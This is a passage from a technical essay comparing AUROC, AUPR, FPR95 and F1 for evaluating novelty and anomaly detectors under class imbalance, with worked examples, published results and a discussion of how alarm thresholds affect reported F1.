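| Poor early retrieval | Beta(4, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.8 |
| Good early retrieval | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 4) | 0.8 |
| Excellent | N(3, 1) | N(0, 1) | 0.98 |
| Perfect | always 1 | always 0 | 1 |

Each sample had 1,000 positives, with 1,000 negatives in the balanced samples and 10,000 in the imbalanced ones. Saito and Rehmsmeier repeated the simulation 1,000 times and plotted the median curves. The ROC curves were the same for both kinds of sample, but the precision-recall curves differed.

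One point on the ROC curve of the classifier with poor early retrieval has a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.16. In the balanced sample, this point gives 500 true positives and 160 false positives, a precision of about 76%. In the imbalanced sample, it gives 500 true positives and 1,600 false positives, a precision of about 24%. Its position on the ROC plot is the same in both samples. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, shows the same effect with two cohorts that have identical ROC curves and an AUROC of 0.934. Average precision is 0.918 in the cohort with 50% positives and 0.463 in the one with 5%.

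To see whether this mattered in practice, Saito and Rehmsmeier searched for genome-wide studies that used support vector machines, a common type of classifier. Thirty-three of the studies they found tested a two-class classifier on a large imbalanced data set. Of these, 22 used ROC analysis and four used precision-recall analysis, including three that used both.

They then re-analysed a study of MiRFinder, a program that searches genomes for microRNA genes. These genes produce short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. They ran MiRFinder and four other tools on two test sets. T1, from the original study, had 819 real microRNAs and 11,060 negatives made by shuffling the letters of real ones. They built T2 from the genome of a worm. It had 111 positives among 13,555 candidates that another program had already picked out as likely functional RNA. Random guessing would have an AUPR of about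 0.069 on T1 and 0.0082 on T2. The lift in the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Tool | AUROC, T1 | AUPR, T1 | AUROC, T2 | AUPR, T2 | Lift, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.106 | 13 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.024 | 2.9 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.559 | 0.886 | 0.054 | 6.6 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.801 | 0.711 | 0.035 | 4.3 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.670 | 0.706 | 0.015 | 1.8 |

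RNAmicro is the clearest case. Its AUROC on T2 looks respectable at 0.886, but its AUPR is only 0.054. MiRFinder does better among its top-ranked candidates, but Saito and Rehmsmeier still read off a precision of only about 0.25 at a recall of 0.25, or roughly 28 genes found and 83 false alarms.

The re-analysis is weaker evidence than the simulation because T2 differs from T1 in more than prevalence. If only prevalence had differed, the AUROCs would not have changed. Four of the five fell by about a quarter, probably because real functional RNA is harder to distinguish from microRNA than shuffled sequences are. The ROC analysis therefore did show a problem with those four tools. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every tool except MiRFinder as close to random on T2. The tools do look that way on a plot whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 1, but RNAmicro's AUPR is more than six times the random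 baseline.

Their diagnosis is more careful than people's citations of it usually are. They blame "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity". Specificity is 1 − FPR, the share of known inputs that the detector does not flag. At its 1% FPR threshold, the invented detector has a specificity of 99%, yet two thirds of its alarms are false. A reader who expects 99% of the alarms to be right has confused the chance of an alarm given a known input with the chance of a known input given an alarm.

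### The defence of the ROC curve

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) defended the curve in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers, drawing negative scores from a normal distribution centred at 0 and positive scores from one centred at 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on the classifier. Each test set had 10,000 items, with positives and negatives in ratios of 1:1, 1:9 or 1:99, and they ran each combination of classifier and ratio 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC was the same at all three ratios, while its AUPR changed drastically. The better classifier always had the higher AUROC.

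Richardson and colleagues also reproduced Saito and Rehmsmeier's early-retrieval simulations. For the classifier with good early retrieval, the same ROC point had a precision of 0.87 when the ratio of positives to negatives was 1:9 and 0.39 when it was 1:99. Saito and Rehmsmeier would take such a gap as a sign that the ROC plot conceals poor performance. Richardson and colleagues answer that the plot contains everything needed to calculate precision except the prevalence, which is omitted by design. The critics of ROC plots accept the mathematics behind this. Saito and Rehmsmeier's 2016 paper on their plotting software, *Precrec*, relies on the one-to-one match between ROC and precision-recall curves, and again attributes the problem to how people read specificity.

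Richardson and colleagues trace the popular belief that class imbalance inflates AUROC to an aside by Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can give an "overly optimistic view" when classes are very uneven. Davis and Goadrich gave an intuition for this but no experiment, and many later authors treated the remark as a rule. Richardson and colleagues cite a literature review by McDermott and colleagues in which 24% of the papers making the claim gave no source and another 30% cited papers that do not make it.

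When unknowns are rare, each one has more influence on AUROC than each known input. With 100 unknowns and 9,900 known inputs, each unknown takes part in 1% of the pairs that AUROC compares and each known input in about 0.01%, so one unknown has 99 times the influence of one known input. This contradicts the explanation in *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, that AUROC can mislead because the abundant normal samples may dominate its value.

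The same paper also claims that a large improvement on the rare class may barely change AUROC. This is true, but not because of imbalance. Suppose a better method moved the 50 unknowns that the invented detector catches at 1% FPR above every known input. The first 50 alarms would then all be correct, whereas catching those unknowns previously meant accepting 99 false alarms. AUROC would rise only from 0.950 to about 0.951. Those unknowns already outscored more than 99% of known inputs, so moving them up would change very few pairwise comparisons. The rise would be the same if half of the inputs were unknown.

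Richardson and colleagues, who defend AUROC, say that it stays constant only if the added known inputs resemble the ones already there. They tested this on a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Adding randomly chosen negatives did not change the AUROC, but adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised it because the test had become easier.

### A ranking question and an alarm question

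The two sides agree on the numbers and disagree mostly about the word "misleading". AUROC measures ranking correctly at any prevalence, so Richardson and colleagues are right that imbalance doesn't inflate it. But it doesn't measure how many alarms will be false, and many readers will draw the wrong conclusion from it, as Saito and Rehmsmeier argue.

A defence of the ROC curve does not fully apply to the AUROC, because the precision at each threshold can be calculated from the prevalence and the full curve, but not from the prevalence and the AUROC. Saito and Rehmsmeier's two early-retrieval classifiers both have an AUROC of 0.8. When each catches half of the positives in the imbalanced sample, one produces about 1,600 false positives, for a precision of 24%, and the other about 625, for a precision of 44%. These figures are calculated from the classifiers' score distributions. The invented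 detector's figures followed from its AUROC only because its scores came from two normal curves of equal width, and real scores need not have that shape.

An operator therefore also needs to know a point on the curve and the prevalence, and published work often provides neither. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds that studies of the pretrial risk scores used in US courts typically report an AUROC but rarely the precision at the threshold in use. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for novelty detection in reinforcement learning systems, uses AUROC to measure how well a detector separates the two classes and reports errors at the alarm threshold separately.

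The AUPR does not show what share of alarms would be false in use either, because it depends on how common unknowns are in the test set. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which trains detectors on examples of unusual inputs, reports the AUPR because anomalies are rare, but its tests use one unknown for every five known inputs. At that ratio and a 1% FPR, the invented detector would have a precision of 0.91. If only one input in a hundred were unknown, its precision would be 0.34 at the same FPR.

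## Choosing between detectors when AUROC and AUPR disagree

Suppose two hypothetical detectors score the same 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unknown. Detector A scores 50 of the unknowns above every known input and the other 50 at random. Detector B spreads all 100 unknowns evenly among the higher-scoring half of the known inputs.

| Metric | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | neither |
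| AUPR | 0.52 | 0.02 | A |
| Best F1 at any threshold | 0.67 | 0.04 | A |
| FPR95 | 0.90 | 0.475 | B |

Someone choosing by AUPR or F1 would take A. Someone choosing by FPR95 would take B, and AUROC gives no help.

### Deriving the numbers

AUROC is the average share of known inputs that an unknown outscores. Half of A's unknowns outscore all the known inputs. The other half have random scores and outscore half of the known inputs on average, so A's AUROC is 0.75. B's unknowns outscore between 50% and 100% of the known inputs, evenly spread, so its AUROC is also 0.75.

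We can calculate FPR95 from the ROC curves. A catches half of the unknowns before its first false alarm and the rest at a constant rate as the FPR rises, so TPR = 0.5 + 0.5 × FPR. For B, TPR = 2 × FPR until the FPR reaches 0.5, when it has caught all the unknowns. At a TPR of 0.95, the FPR is 0.90 for A and 0.475 for B, so A raises 8,910 false alarms and B about 4,700.

The 100 unknowns sit among 4,950 known inputs, so B raises 49.5 false alarms for every unknown it catches. Its precision is therefore 1/50.5, just under 0.02, at every level of recall. This makes its precision-recall curve flat, with an AUPR of 0.02. Because precision is constant, F1 is highest when recall is 1, where it reaches 0.04.

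A's precision is 1 until recall reaches 0.5, which contributes 0.5 to the AUPR. After that, each further unknown costs 198 false alarms and precision collapses. At recall r above 0.5 the FPR is 2r − 1, so

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)(2r − 1)).

With π = 0.01, the area under this part of the curve is only 0.016, and the total area is 0.52. F1 peaks at 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67 just before the first false alarm, where precision is 1 and recall is 0.5.

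The two ROC curves cross where 0.5 + 0.5 × FPR equals 2 × FPR, at an FPR of 1/3 and a TPR of 2/3. A produces fewer false alarms when an operator needs to catch fewer than two thirds of the unknowns, and B produces fewer when the operator needs to catch more.

### Disagreement requires crossing curves

The crossing matters because of a theorem that Davis and Goadrich proved in 2006. On a fixed test set, one detector's ROC curve dominates another's, meaning it lies on or above it everywhere, if and only if its precision-recall curve also dominates.

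The proof compares the two detectors at thresholds where they catch the same number of unknowns. If one has a lower FPR there, it raises fewer false alarms, so its precision is higher. Conversely, if its precision is higher, its FPR must be lower. A detector that dominates is therefore at least as good on AUROC, AUPR, best F1 and FPR95, and these metrics can rank two detectors in opposite orders only if the curves cross.

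Some families of scores never produce ROC curves that cross. *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores* (2026) notes that if known and unknown scores follow two normal curves of equal width, moving the curves further apart raises the TPR at every FPR. AUROC and AUPR would therefore rank two such detectors the same way on the same inputs. The paper warns that this guarantee doesn't extend beyond the normal model. With other distributions, the gap between the average scores, measured in standard deviations, can grow while AUROC falls.

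Davis and Goadrich also gave a case in which the two areas point in opposite directions, on a test set with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

| | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Curve I comes from a ranking with over half of the positives near the top. Curve II looks like a better version of detector B. Its AUROC and AUPR match those from spreading all 20 positives evenly among the top quarter of the negatives, since 20 positives among 500 negatives give a precision of 20/520, or 0.038. Davis and Goadrich used the example to show that an algorithm trained to maximise AUROC may not maximise AUPR, but they did not say which a developer should maximise.

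Published comparisons also contain pairs like this. In *What Information Matters?*, Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) tested detectors for unknown nodes in graphs such as citation networks. The figures below are percentages for a version of the PubMed network with altered links. TIDE is their own method, and DeGEM is an earlier detector that they combined with it.

| | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
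| TIDE | 97.25 | 79.76 | 12.97 |
| DeGEM + TIDE | 97.20 | 55.60 | 8.44 |

The AUROCs are practically equal, but TIDE alone is 24 points ahead on AUPR and the combination is ahead on FPR95. The AUPR gap is far too big to be noise. The FPR95 gap is less certain because it is only slightly larger than the spread of 3.87 points that Wang and colleagues report for TIDE. The rare class in this test is probably the known nodes rather than the unknown ones. On PubMed, a detector with an AUROC of about 50% had an AUPR of about 5%, so whichever class they treated as positive was rare, and they seem to have made a great many unknown nodes. The example shows that the metrics can disagree about real detectors, but not which of these two would be better at finding rare unknowns.

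### How each area weights false alarms

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, attacked the common belief that AUPR is the better metric whenever positives are rare. Their first theorem writes the two areas in the same form:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

Both averages are over the unknown inputs, with t set to each input's score in turn. FPR(t) is the share of known inputs that score above t, and flagged(t) is the share of all inputs that do.

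The first line is the pairwise definition of AUROC, in which a comparison between an unknown and a known input counts against the detector exactly when the known input scores higher. The second line averages the precision at each unknown's score, where (1 − π) × FPR / flagged is the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms.

Detector B shows how different the two averages are. Take one of its best-ranked unknowns, with 1% of known inputs above it, and its worst-ranked one, with 50% above it. In the AUROC formula, the first contributes an FPR of 0.01 and the second 0.50. The AUPR formula divides each FPR by the fraction of all inputs flagged so far, which cancels nearly all of this difference. B has flagged about 1.01% of inputs when it reaches the first unknown and 50.5% when it reaches the second, so the ratio is 0.99 in both cases. Known inputs make up nearly all of what B has flagged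 at every unknown, and its AUPR is 0.02. For A, the ratio is 0 for the top half of the unknowns and averages 0.98 for the others, which again gives an AUPR of 0.52.

McDermott and colleagues read the formula as a weighting, in which AUROC gives every unknown's FPR the same weight and AUPR weights it by the inverse of the share of inputs flagged. The weight is 100 at a threshold that flags 1% of inputs and 2 at one that flags half. The share flagged depends on the detector, so two detectors on the same test set get somewhat different weights. But a false alarm near the top of the list still lowers the AUPR much more than one further down.

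### What one correction is worth

Their second theorem applies the same idea to the smallest improvement a detector can make, which is to swap an unknown with the known input ranked directly above it. McDermott and colleagues claim that every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, while swaps at higher scores raise AUPR more.

Suppose a detector ranks ten inputs from most to least novel, and the two unknowns rank 2nd and 8th. There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of an unknown and a known input. The higher unknown outscores seven known inputs and the lower one outscores two, so AUROC is 9/16. Swapping either unknown with the known input just above it would raise AUROC to 10/16. Before either swap, average precision, used here for the AUPR, is (1/2 + 2/8) / 2 = 0.375.

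| Ranks of the unknowns | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 (original) | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| 1 and 8 (top mistake corrected) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 and 7 (lower mistake corrected) | 0.625 | 0.393 |

The correction at the top raises average precision by 0.25 and the one lower down by 0.018, a ratio of 14.

The half of the theorem about AUPR is not quite right as stated, though. From the definition of average precision, moving an unknown up from rank r + 1 to rank r adds

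k / (P × r × (r + 1)),

where P is the number of unknowns in the test set and k is the number among the top r + 1. The gain falls quickly with rank but rises with k. Suppose that the unknowns in a list of ten rank 5th, 6th, 7th and 9th. Average precision is 0.352. Moving the 5th up to 4th raises it to 0.364, and moving the 9th up to 8th raises it to 0.365, so the lower correction is worth slightly more. The proof treats the gain as depending only on the share of inputs flagged, which leaves out k.

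The theorem needs only this small repair and still describes what AUPR tends to prioritise. When unknowns are rare, k usually grows far more slowly than r × (r + 1). For detector B, a correction near rank 100 adds about ten times as much to AUPR as one near rank 1,000.

### Groups with different prevalences

Because AUPR emphasizes the top of the ranking, it can favor some groups of inputs over others when one detector serves several groups. For example, a detector might watch two cameras, with unknown objects fairly common at the first and very rare at the second. Inputs from the first camera will tend to fill the top of the combined ranking, so a developer who picks the version with the best overall AUPR will tend to pick one that has improved on the first camera, even if it has not improved on the second.

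McDermott and colleagues state this formally in their third theorem. They assume that the scores for the rarer group are calibrated, which means that among inputs with a score of 0.3, 30% really are positive. As the prevalence of positives in that group goes to zero, the probability that the correction that raises AUPR most involves only inputs from the other group goes to 1. The key step is that, under calibration, the share of a group that scores above τ can't exceed the group's prevalence divided by τ. At a prevalence of 0.1%, at most 0.2% of the group can score above 0.5, so almost none of the group is in the range where corrections raise AUPR most.

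Calibration is a demanding assumption for novelty detection because most novelty scores are not probabilities that an input is unknown. McDermott and colleagues call it one of the theorem's largest limitations. A detector that scored the quiet camera's inputs too high would rank many of them at the top, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The proof also relies on the second theorem's claim that the highest correction is always the best one.

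They then simulated the effect with two groups whose prevalences were 5% and 1%, drawing scores to give an AUROC of about 0.85. In one simulation, with 200 inputs per group, a program made 50 successive corrections, each chosen to improve either AUROC or AUPR. In the other, with 100 inputs per group, the program took 25 steps. At each step, it tried several random reshuffles that moved inputs by up to three places and kept the one with the best AUROC or the best AUPR. They repeated each simulation on 20 random data sets.

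Both groups improved together when the program optimised AUROC. When it optimised AUPR, the group with the higher prevalence improved more than the other, whose AUROC fell in the reshuffling simulation.

The reshuffling result is more convincing because the first simulation had the second theorem built in. The program corrected the highest-scoring mistake without computing which correction would raise AUPR most. Both simulations were also tiny. A group of 100 or 200 inputs at a prevalence of 1% has only one or two positives, and its AUROC depends entirely on where those rank.

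The test on real data used four data sets common in fairness research, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and deaths in intensive care. McDermott and colleagues split each one by sex and by race, which gave eight comparisons. They trained many models with different settings, using XGBoost, a popular program that combines decision trees. Then they checked whether the higher-prevalence group's AUROC exceeded the other group's by more in models with a high overall AUPR than in models with a high overall AUROC.

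The results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but a high AUPR was associated with a larger gap when the prevalences were further apart. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the difference in prevalence and the strength of the effect was 0.905 (p = 0.002).

McDermott and colleagues describe the effect as mild and suggest that the groups' prevalences were too similar to show a larger one. The largest ratio between prevalences was 2.8, for income by sex (30.1% against 10.7%), compared with 5 in the simulation. Positives also weren't rare in any of these data sets, which is a bigger problem for judging novelty detectors. The lowest prevalence in any group was 9.3%, and in the bar exam data most people were positives. The eight comparisons also aren't independent, since they come from only four data sets. I therefore consider the group effect well motivated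 in theory but only lightly tested at the prevalences a novelty detector would face.

Favouring the camera with more unknown objects makes sense when both cameras feed one review queue and the aim is to find as many unknowns as possible. It is a fault when a missed object at the camera with fewer unknowns matters just as much and nobody looks at that camera's results separately.

### How the preference for AUPR spread

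McDermott and colleagues also traced the belief that AUPR is better under imbalance. They searched more than 1.5 million papers by keyword, had two language models screen the candidates, and checked the results by hand. They found 424 papers that make some version of the claim. Of these, 167 (39%) gave no citation, and 135 (32%) cited only papers that do not make the claim. Richardson and colleagues quoted lower shares, 24% and 30%, from the same review, perhaps from an earlier version of it.

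The most common mistaken citation was to Davis and Goadrich, in 144 of the papers. They say they prefer precision-recall curves for highly skewed data, but that is different from preferring the area under the curve. A reader can pick out the relevant threshold from the curve, while the area mixes all the thresholds together.

Many of the papers argue that AUPR must be stricter because it is lower. McDermott and colleagues answer that raising AUROC to a power would also lower it, without changing which detector came first. The size of a single value matters when interpreting it, as the previous section described, but comparing two detectors depends only on their order. Another common argument is that AUPR ignores true negatives. This matters little on a fixed test set, because the number of true negatives follows directly from the number of false positives.

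Recent papers still make this claim. Wang and colleagues (2026), whose PubMed results show the two metrics disagreeing, write that AUROC can be overly optimistic when unknowns are rare and that AUPR is more suitable, without citing a source. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), a paper on finding industrial anomalies, gives the argument about true negatives. Most such papers report both metrics, so the claim does little harm. It has more effect in *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025), where the researchers chose which classifier to test by its AUPR on validation data, reasoning that AUPR concentrates on the positive class. If two candidates' curves crossed, the choice of metric could have decided which one was tested.

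By contrast, *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) uses AUROC and cites McDermott and colleagues as the reason, including their warning about subgroups.

No one seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the theorems. The closest reply is medical guidance that mostly agrees with them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and warns against confusing class imbalance with the costs of errors. It explains that AUPR is lower than AUROC under imbalance because the two measure different things. It also criticizes AUPR for lacking a clear interpretation and for depending on prevalence, which it does not consider part of measuring how well a model separates two classes.

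### Choosing by the cost of errors

If neither area is better in general, the choice has to come from what errors cost. Let k be the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one missed unknown. The cost of running a detector at a given threshold, measured in false alarms, is then

k × missed unknowns + false alarms.

The operator finds the cheapest threshold for each detector and compares the detectors there. For A and B on 10,000 inputs, that gives:

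| k | A's cheapest threshold | A's cost | B's cheapest threshold | B's cost | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | flag the top 50 | 500 | flag nothing | 1,000 | A |
| 50 | flag the top 50 | 2,500 | flag the top half | 4,950 | A |
| 99 | flag the top 50 | 4,950 | flag the top half | 4,950 | equal |
| 150 | flag the top 50 | 7,500 | flag the top half | 4,950 | B |
| 1,000 | flag everything | 9,900 | flag the top half | 4,950 | B |

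At k = 10, the operator would do better to switch B off. At k = 1,000, flagging everything would be better than using A. The break-even point is k = 99.

For any pair of detectors, the rule is to take the one whose ROC curve reaches the highest value of

TPR − FPR × (1 − π) / (π × k).

The fraction is the minimum gain in TPR that justifies each unit increase in FPR. At k = 10 and a prevalence of 1% it is 9.9, so raising FPR by one percentage point is worthwhile only if TPR rises by at least 9.9 points. Only the steep, left-hand end of a ROC curve has a slope that high. As k grows, the fraction shrinks, and the best threshold moves down the ranking.

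This fraction includes both prevalence and cost. If an operator's costs stay the same, rarer unknowns push the best threshold towards the top of the list, where AUPR puts most of its weight. McDermott and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that the choice between the two metrics depends on the purpose of the model and "not class imbalance at all". The many people who use AUPR when positives are rare have a good reason, but they mistakenly leave out k, which can cancel the effect of prevalence completely.

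### Testing the advice on novelty detectors

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are harmful, when several groups need equal treatment, or when nobody knows how harmful each kind of error is. They recommend AUPR when false alarms are harmful and there is only one group to consider, as when chemists choose a few candidate molecules for expensive experiments. They still advise researchers to report both.

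In safety monitoring, a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, because one undetected unknown could cause an accident. For detectors A and B, following the advice at least avoids choosing the wrong detector for its much higher AUPR, but their AUROCs are tied and so can't identify the right one. AUROC can also be higher for the wrong detector. Suppose a developer improves A so that it puts 60 of the 100 unknowns at the top and scores the other 40 at random. Its AUROC rises to 0.80, against 0.75 for B. But its FPR95 is 0.875, still far worse than B's 0.475, and B does less total harm whenever a miss is more than about 124 times as bad as a false alarm. AUROC gives equal weight to corrections everywhere in the ranking, but when misses are this serious, the lowest-ranked unknowns matter most. Both AUROC and AUPR are therefore unsuitable here, though AUROC is less so. FPR95, or the FPR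 at whatever recall the operator requires, is a more direct way to choose between the detectors.

AUPR is the better guide when a team can check only a few alarms because, as McDermott and colleagues argue, reviewers see only the top of the list. The table shows how many of the 100 unknowns a team would find with each detector, depending on how many alarms the team can check out of 10,000 inputs.

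| Alarms checked | Unknowns found with A | Unknowns found with B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 500 | 52 | 10 |
| 3,367 | 67 | 67 |
| 5,050 | 75 | 100 |

B is the better choice only for a team that can check more than a third of all inputs, and such a team has little need for a detector.

AUPR can mislead here too, because it covers the whole ranked list and the reviewers see only the top of it. Suppose the team can check ten alarms. One detector ranks ten unknowns first and gives the other 90 unknowns random scores. Another ranks ten known inputs first and all 100 unknowns straight after them. The second has an AUPR of 0.76 and the first only 0.11, yet the team would find ten unknowns with the first and none with the second. The example is extreme, but any team that knows how many alarms it can check can compare detectors by the number of unknowns among that many top-ranked inputs, instead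 of by AUROC or AUPR.

Some operators will tolerate only a certain share of false alarms, because staff stop responding to a system that is usually wrong. For these operators, Guéneau and colleagues propose an area metric that averages the best achievable recall over different caps on the share of alarms that are false. If at most half of the alarms may be false, A catches 50 unknowns and B catches none, because 98% of B's alarms are false at every threshold.

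For researchers who compare methods on a public benchmark with no operator in mind, McDermott and colleagues prefer AUROC because it treats every correction alike. I find this only partly convincing when unknowns are rare, because much of the AUROC then depends on thresholds that would flag a third or half of all inputs, and few people would run a detector that way. AUPR avoids this but ties the comparison to the prevalence of the test set, which the benchmark's designers may have picked for convenience. A researcher can often avoid the choice by plotting both detectors' ROC curves. If one curve dominates, its detector is better at every prevalence and however misses are weighted against false alarms. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B at a recall of two thirds, a future operator can use the crossing point to choose a detector.

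## Setting the alarm threshold and computing F1

ROC curves compare two detectors across all thresholds, but an operator has to run a detector at a single threshold. F1 depends on both the detector and the threshold, so the same detector can have very different F1 scores at different thresholds.

*VAE-Inf* reports enough results to show how large the difference is. One of its tests uses 98 fraudulent and 56,864 legitimate card payments, with fraud as the positive class. In the first row below, the F1 is the paper's average over ten runs, and the counts are calculated from it. In the other rows, the counts come from the paper, and the ratios are calculated from them.

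| Threshold rule | Frauds caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag as many payments as there are frauds | 82 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Reuse a cutoff from training | 86 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Aim for a 1% FPR on held-out legitimate payments | 88 | 607 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Aim for 90% recall on held-out frauds | 89 | 2,617 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.06 |

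These are all scores for one detector, apart from variation between training runs. A reader who saw 0.84 in one paper and 0.22 in another would probably assume the first detector was much better.

### A chosen false positive rate

The first way to set a threshold uses only known inputs. The developer holds some out of training, scores them with the detector and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To allow an FPR of δ with n held-out inputs, *VAE-Inf* takes the score at rank (1 − δ) × (n + 1), rounded up, and flags any input that scores higher.

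With 999 held-out inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. A new known input is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places among the held-out scores, and ten of those are above the threshold, so its chance of a false alarm is 1%. With fewer than 99 held-out inputs at the same target, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list, so the detector never raises an alarm.

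A developer can do all this before any unknown has appeared. The only assumption is that future known inputs will resemble the held-out ones, which can fail if, say, a camera lens gets dirty. On the card payments, the 1% target produced an FPR of 1.07% on the test set.

This rule compares detectors fairly at the chosen FPR, but F1 is a poor way to report the result. With 607 false alarms, a detector that caught all 98 frauds would have an F1 of only 0.24. The 0.22 in the table is therefore close to the maximum, although it looks poor. Recall is a clearer way to compare detectors here, because the rule has already fixed the FPR.

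### A quantile equal to the assumed prevalence

The second rule ranks a batch of inputs and flags the top fraction, set to the assumed prevalence. If that prevalence is exactly right, precision, recall and F1 are equal.

To see why, suppose the batch contains P unknowns and the detector flags P inputs. The flagged inputs number TP + FP and the unknowns number TP + FN. Both sums equal P, so FP = FN, and

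precision = TP / (TP + FP) = TP / P = TP / (TP + FN) = recall.

The harmonic mean of two equal numbers is that same number, so F1 is also TP / P. Conversely, if precision and recall are equal and above zero, their denominators must be equal, so the detector flagged exactly as many inputs as there were unknowns.

Readers can therefore recognize this rule when a results table has identical columns for precision, recall and F1. If a paper gives only F1, they can multiply it by the number of unknowns. For a single run under this rule, the result should be a whole number, within rounding.

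Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, notes that information retrieval researchers call the score at this threshold R-precision. He includes accuracy among the measures that are equal there, which isn't literally true. On the card payments, accuracy would be 0.999 when precision, recall and F1 are 0.84. But at this threshold all four depend only on the number of unknowns caught, so they rank detectors in the same order.

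*VAE-Inf* computes every F1 this way because most of the rival methods come without a threshold. Flagging the same share of inputs with each method treats them equally, but it also gives them all information that an operator would lack. In one experiment on network attacks, the paper cut the share of attacks in the training data to about 0.20% and left it at 2.44% in the test data. A developer who took the prevalence from the training data would have flagged about 38 of the 19,066 test inputs. Even if all 38 had been attacks, F1 would have been only 0.15, because the test set contained 466 attacks. The paper reports 0.94, which is possible only if the share flagged is close to the true share.

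The rule also measures detectors at only one point near the top of the ranking. On the card payments, two of the rival methods, DeepSAD and FeaWAD, have average F1s of 0.82 and 0.60. With thresholds set for a 1% FPR, each misses 11 of the 98 frauds. DeepSAD is much better if a bank can check only about 100 payments, but the two perform equally well if it can check 600.

### An assumed prevalence that is wrong by a factor of five

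Before unknowns appear, their prevalence has to be guessed. The table shows how a bad guess affects the invented detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on 10,000 inputs, 100 of them unknown. The counts are calculated from the detector's two normal curves and rounded to whole inputs.

| Assumed prevalence | Inputs flagged | Unknowns caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
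| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 1% (correct) | 100 | 42 | 58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 500 | 73 | 427 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

F1 drops by about 40% with either guess, but for different reasons. With the low guess, the alarms are reliable but the detector misses 84 unknowns. With the high guess, it catches most unknowns, but 85% of its alarms are false.

A badly set threshold lowers F1 more for better detectors. If there are 100 unknowns, a perfect detector that flags 20 inputs has a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 1, and one that flags 500 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2. In both cases, F1 falls from 1 to 0.33. Flagging five times too few or too many inputs therefore limits every detector's F1 to at most 0.33, which makes a strong method look only slightly better than a mediocre one.

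A fixed share also ignores changes over time. An operator who flags the top 1% of each day's 10,000 inputs gets 100 alarms on a day with no unknowns, all of them false, and still only 100 on a day with 500 unknowns. (A developer who instead takes the top 1% of scores from known data alone has really chosen an FPR of 1%.)

### The threshold with the best F1 on the test set

The third rule is to try every threshold on the test set and report the highest F1. This requires the true label of every test input, so no operator could do it before unknowns appear. The scores don't have to be probabilities. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks inputs in the same order as their true probabilities can reach the best possible F-measure with the right threshold.

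Tuning the threshold on the test labels gives the highest F1 the detector could achieve, so it is unfair to compare that score with an F1 from a threshold fixed in advance. The invented detector's best F1 is 0.42, but it scores 0.22 at a 5% FPR. Tuning the threshold this way could nearly double an existing method's F1 with no other change to the method.

Tuning the threshold can also raise F1 by luck. On a list of ten inputs with three unknowns, like the one at the start, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.46. If the scores are random and the tester afterwards picks the threshold with the highest F1, that F1 averages 0.58 over all 120 possible placements of the unknowns.

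Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, 2014) call this a winner's curse, because the threshold with the best F1 on one sample will usually do worse on the next. They simulated classifiers with random scores, choosing each threshold on a million examples. When positives were rare, the chosen threshold often flagged only a small fraction of the examples, although flagging everything has the best expected F1. Choosing the threshold on a separate validation set with labelled unknowns removes the unfair advantage, provided those unknowns resemble the ones in the test set.

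### Why the best threshold is half the best F1

Lipton and colleagues also found that a classifier with calibrated probabilities maximises F1 by flagging every input whose probability is at least half of the best achievable F1. Calibrated means that, for example, 30% of the inputs given a probability of 0.3 are positive.

The reasoning is easiest to follow one input at a time. Suppose the detector has flagged K inputs and the batch contains P unknowns, so that

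F1 = 2TP / (K + P).

Flagging one more input, with probability s of being unknown, adds 2s to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2s is greater than its current value, or equivalently if s is greater than F1 / 2. The detector should therefore flag inputs from most to least likely to be unknown, and stop when the next input's probability is below half of the F1 reached so far. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5.

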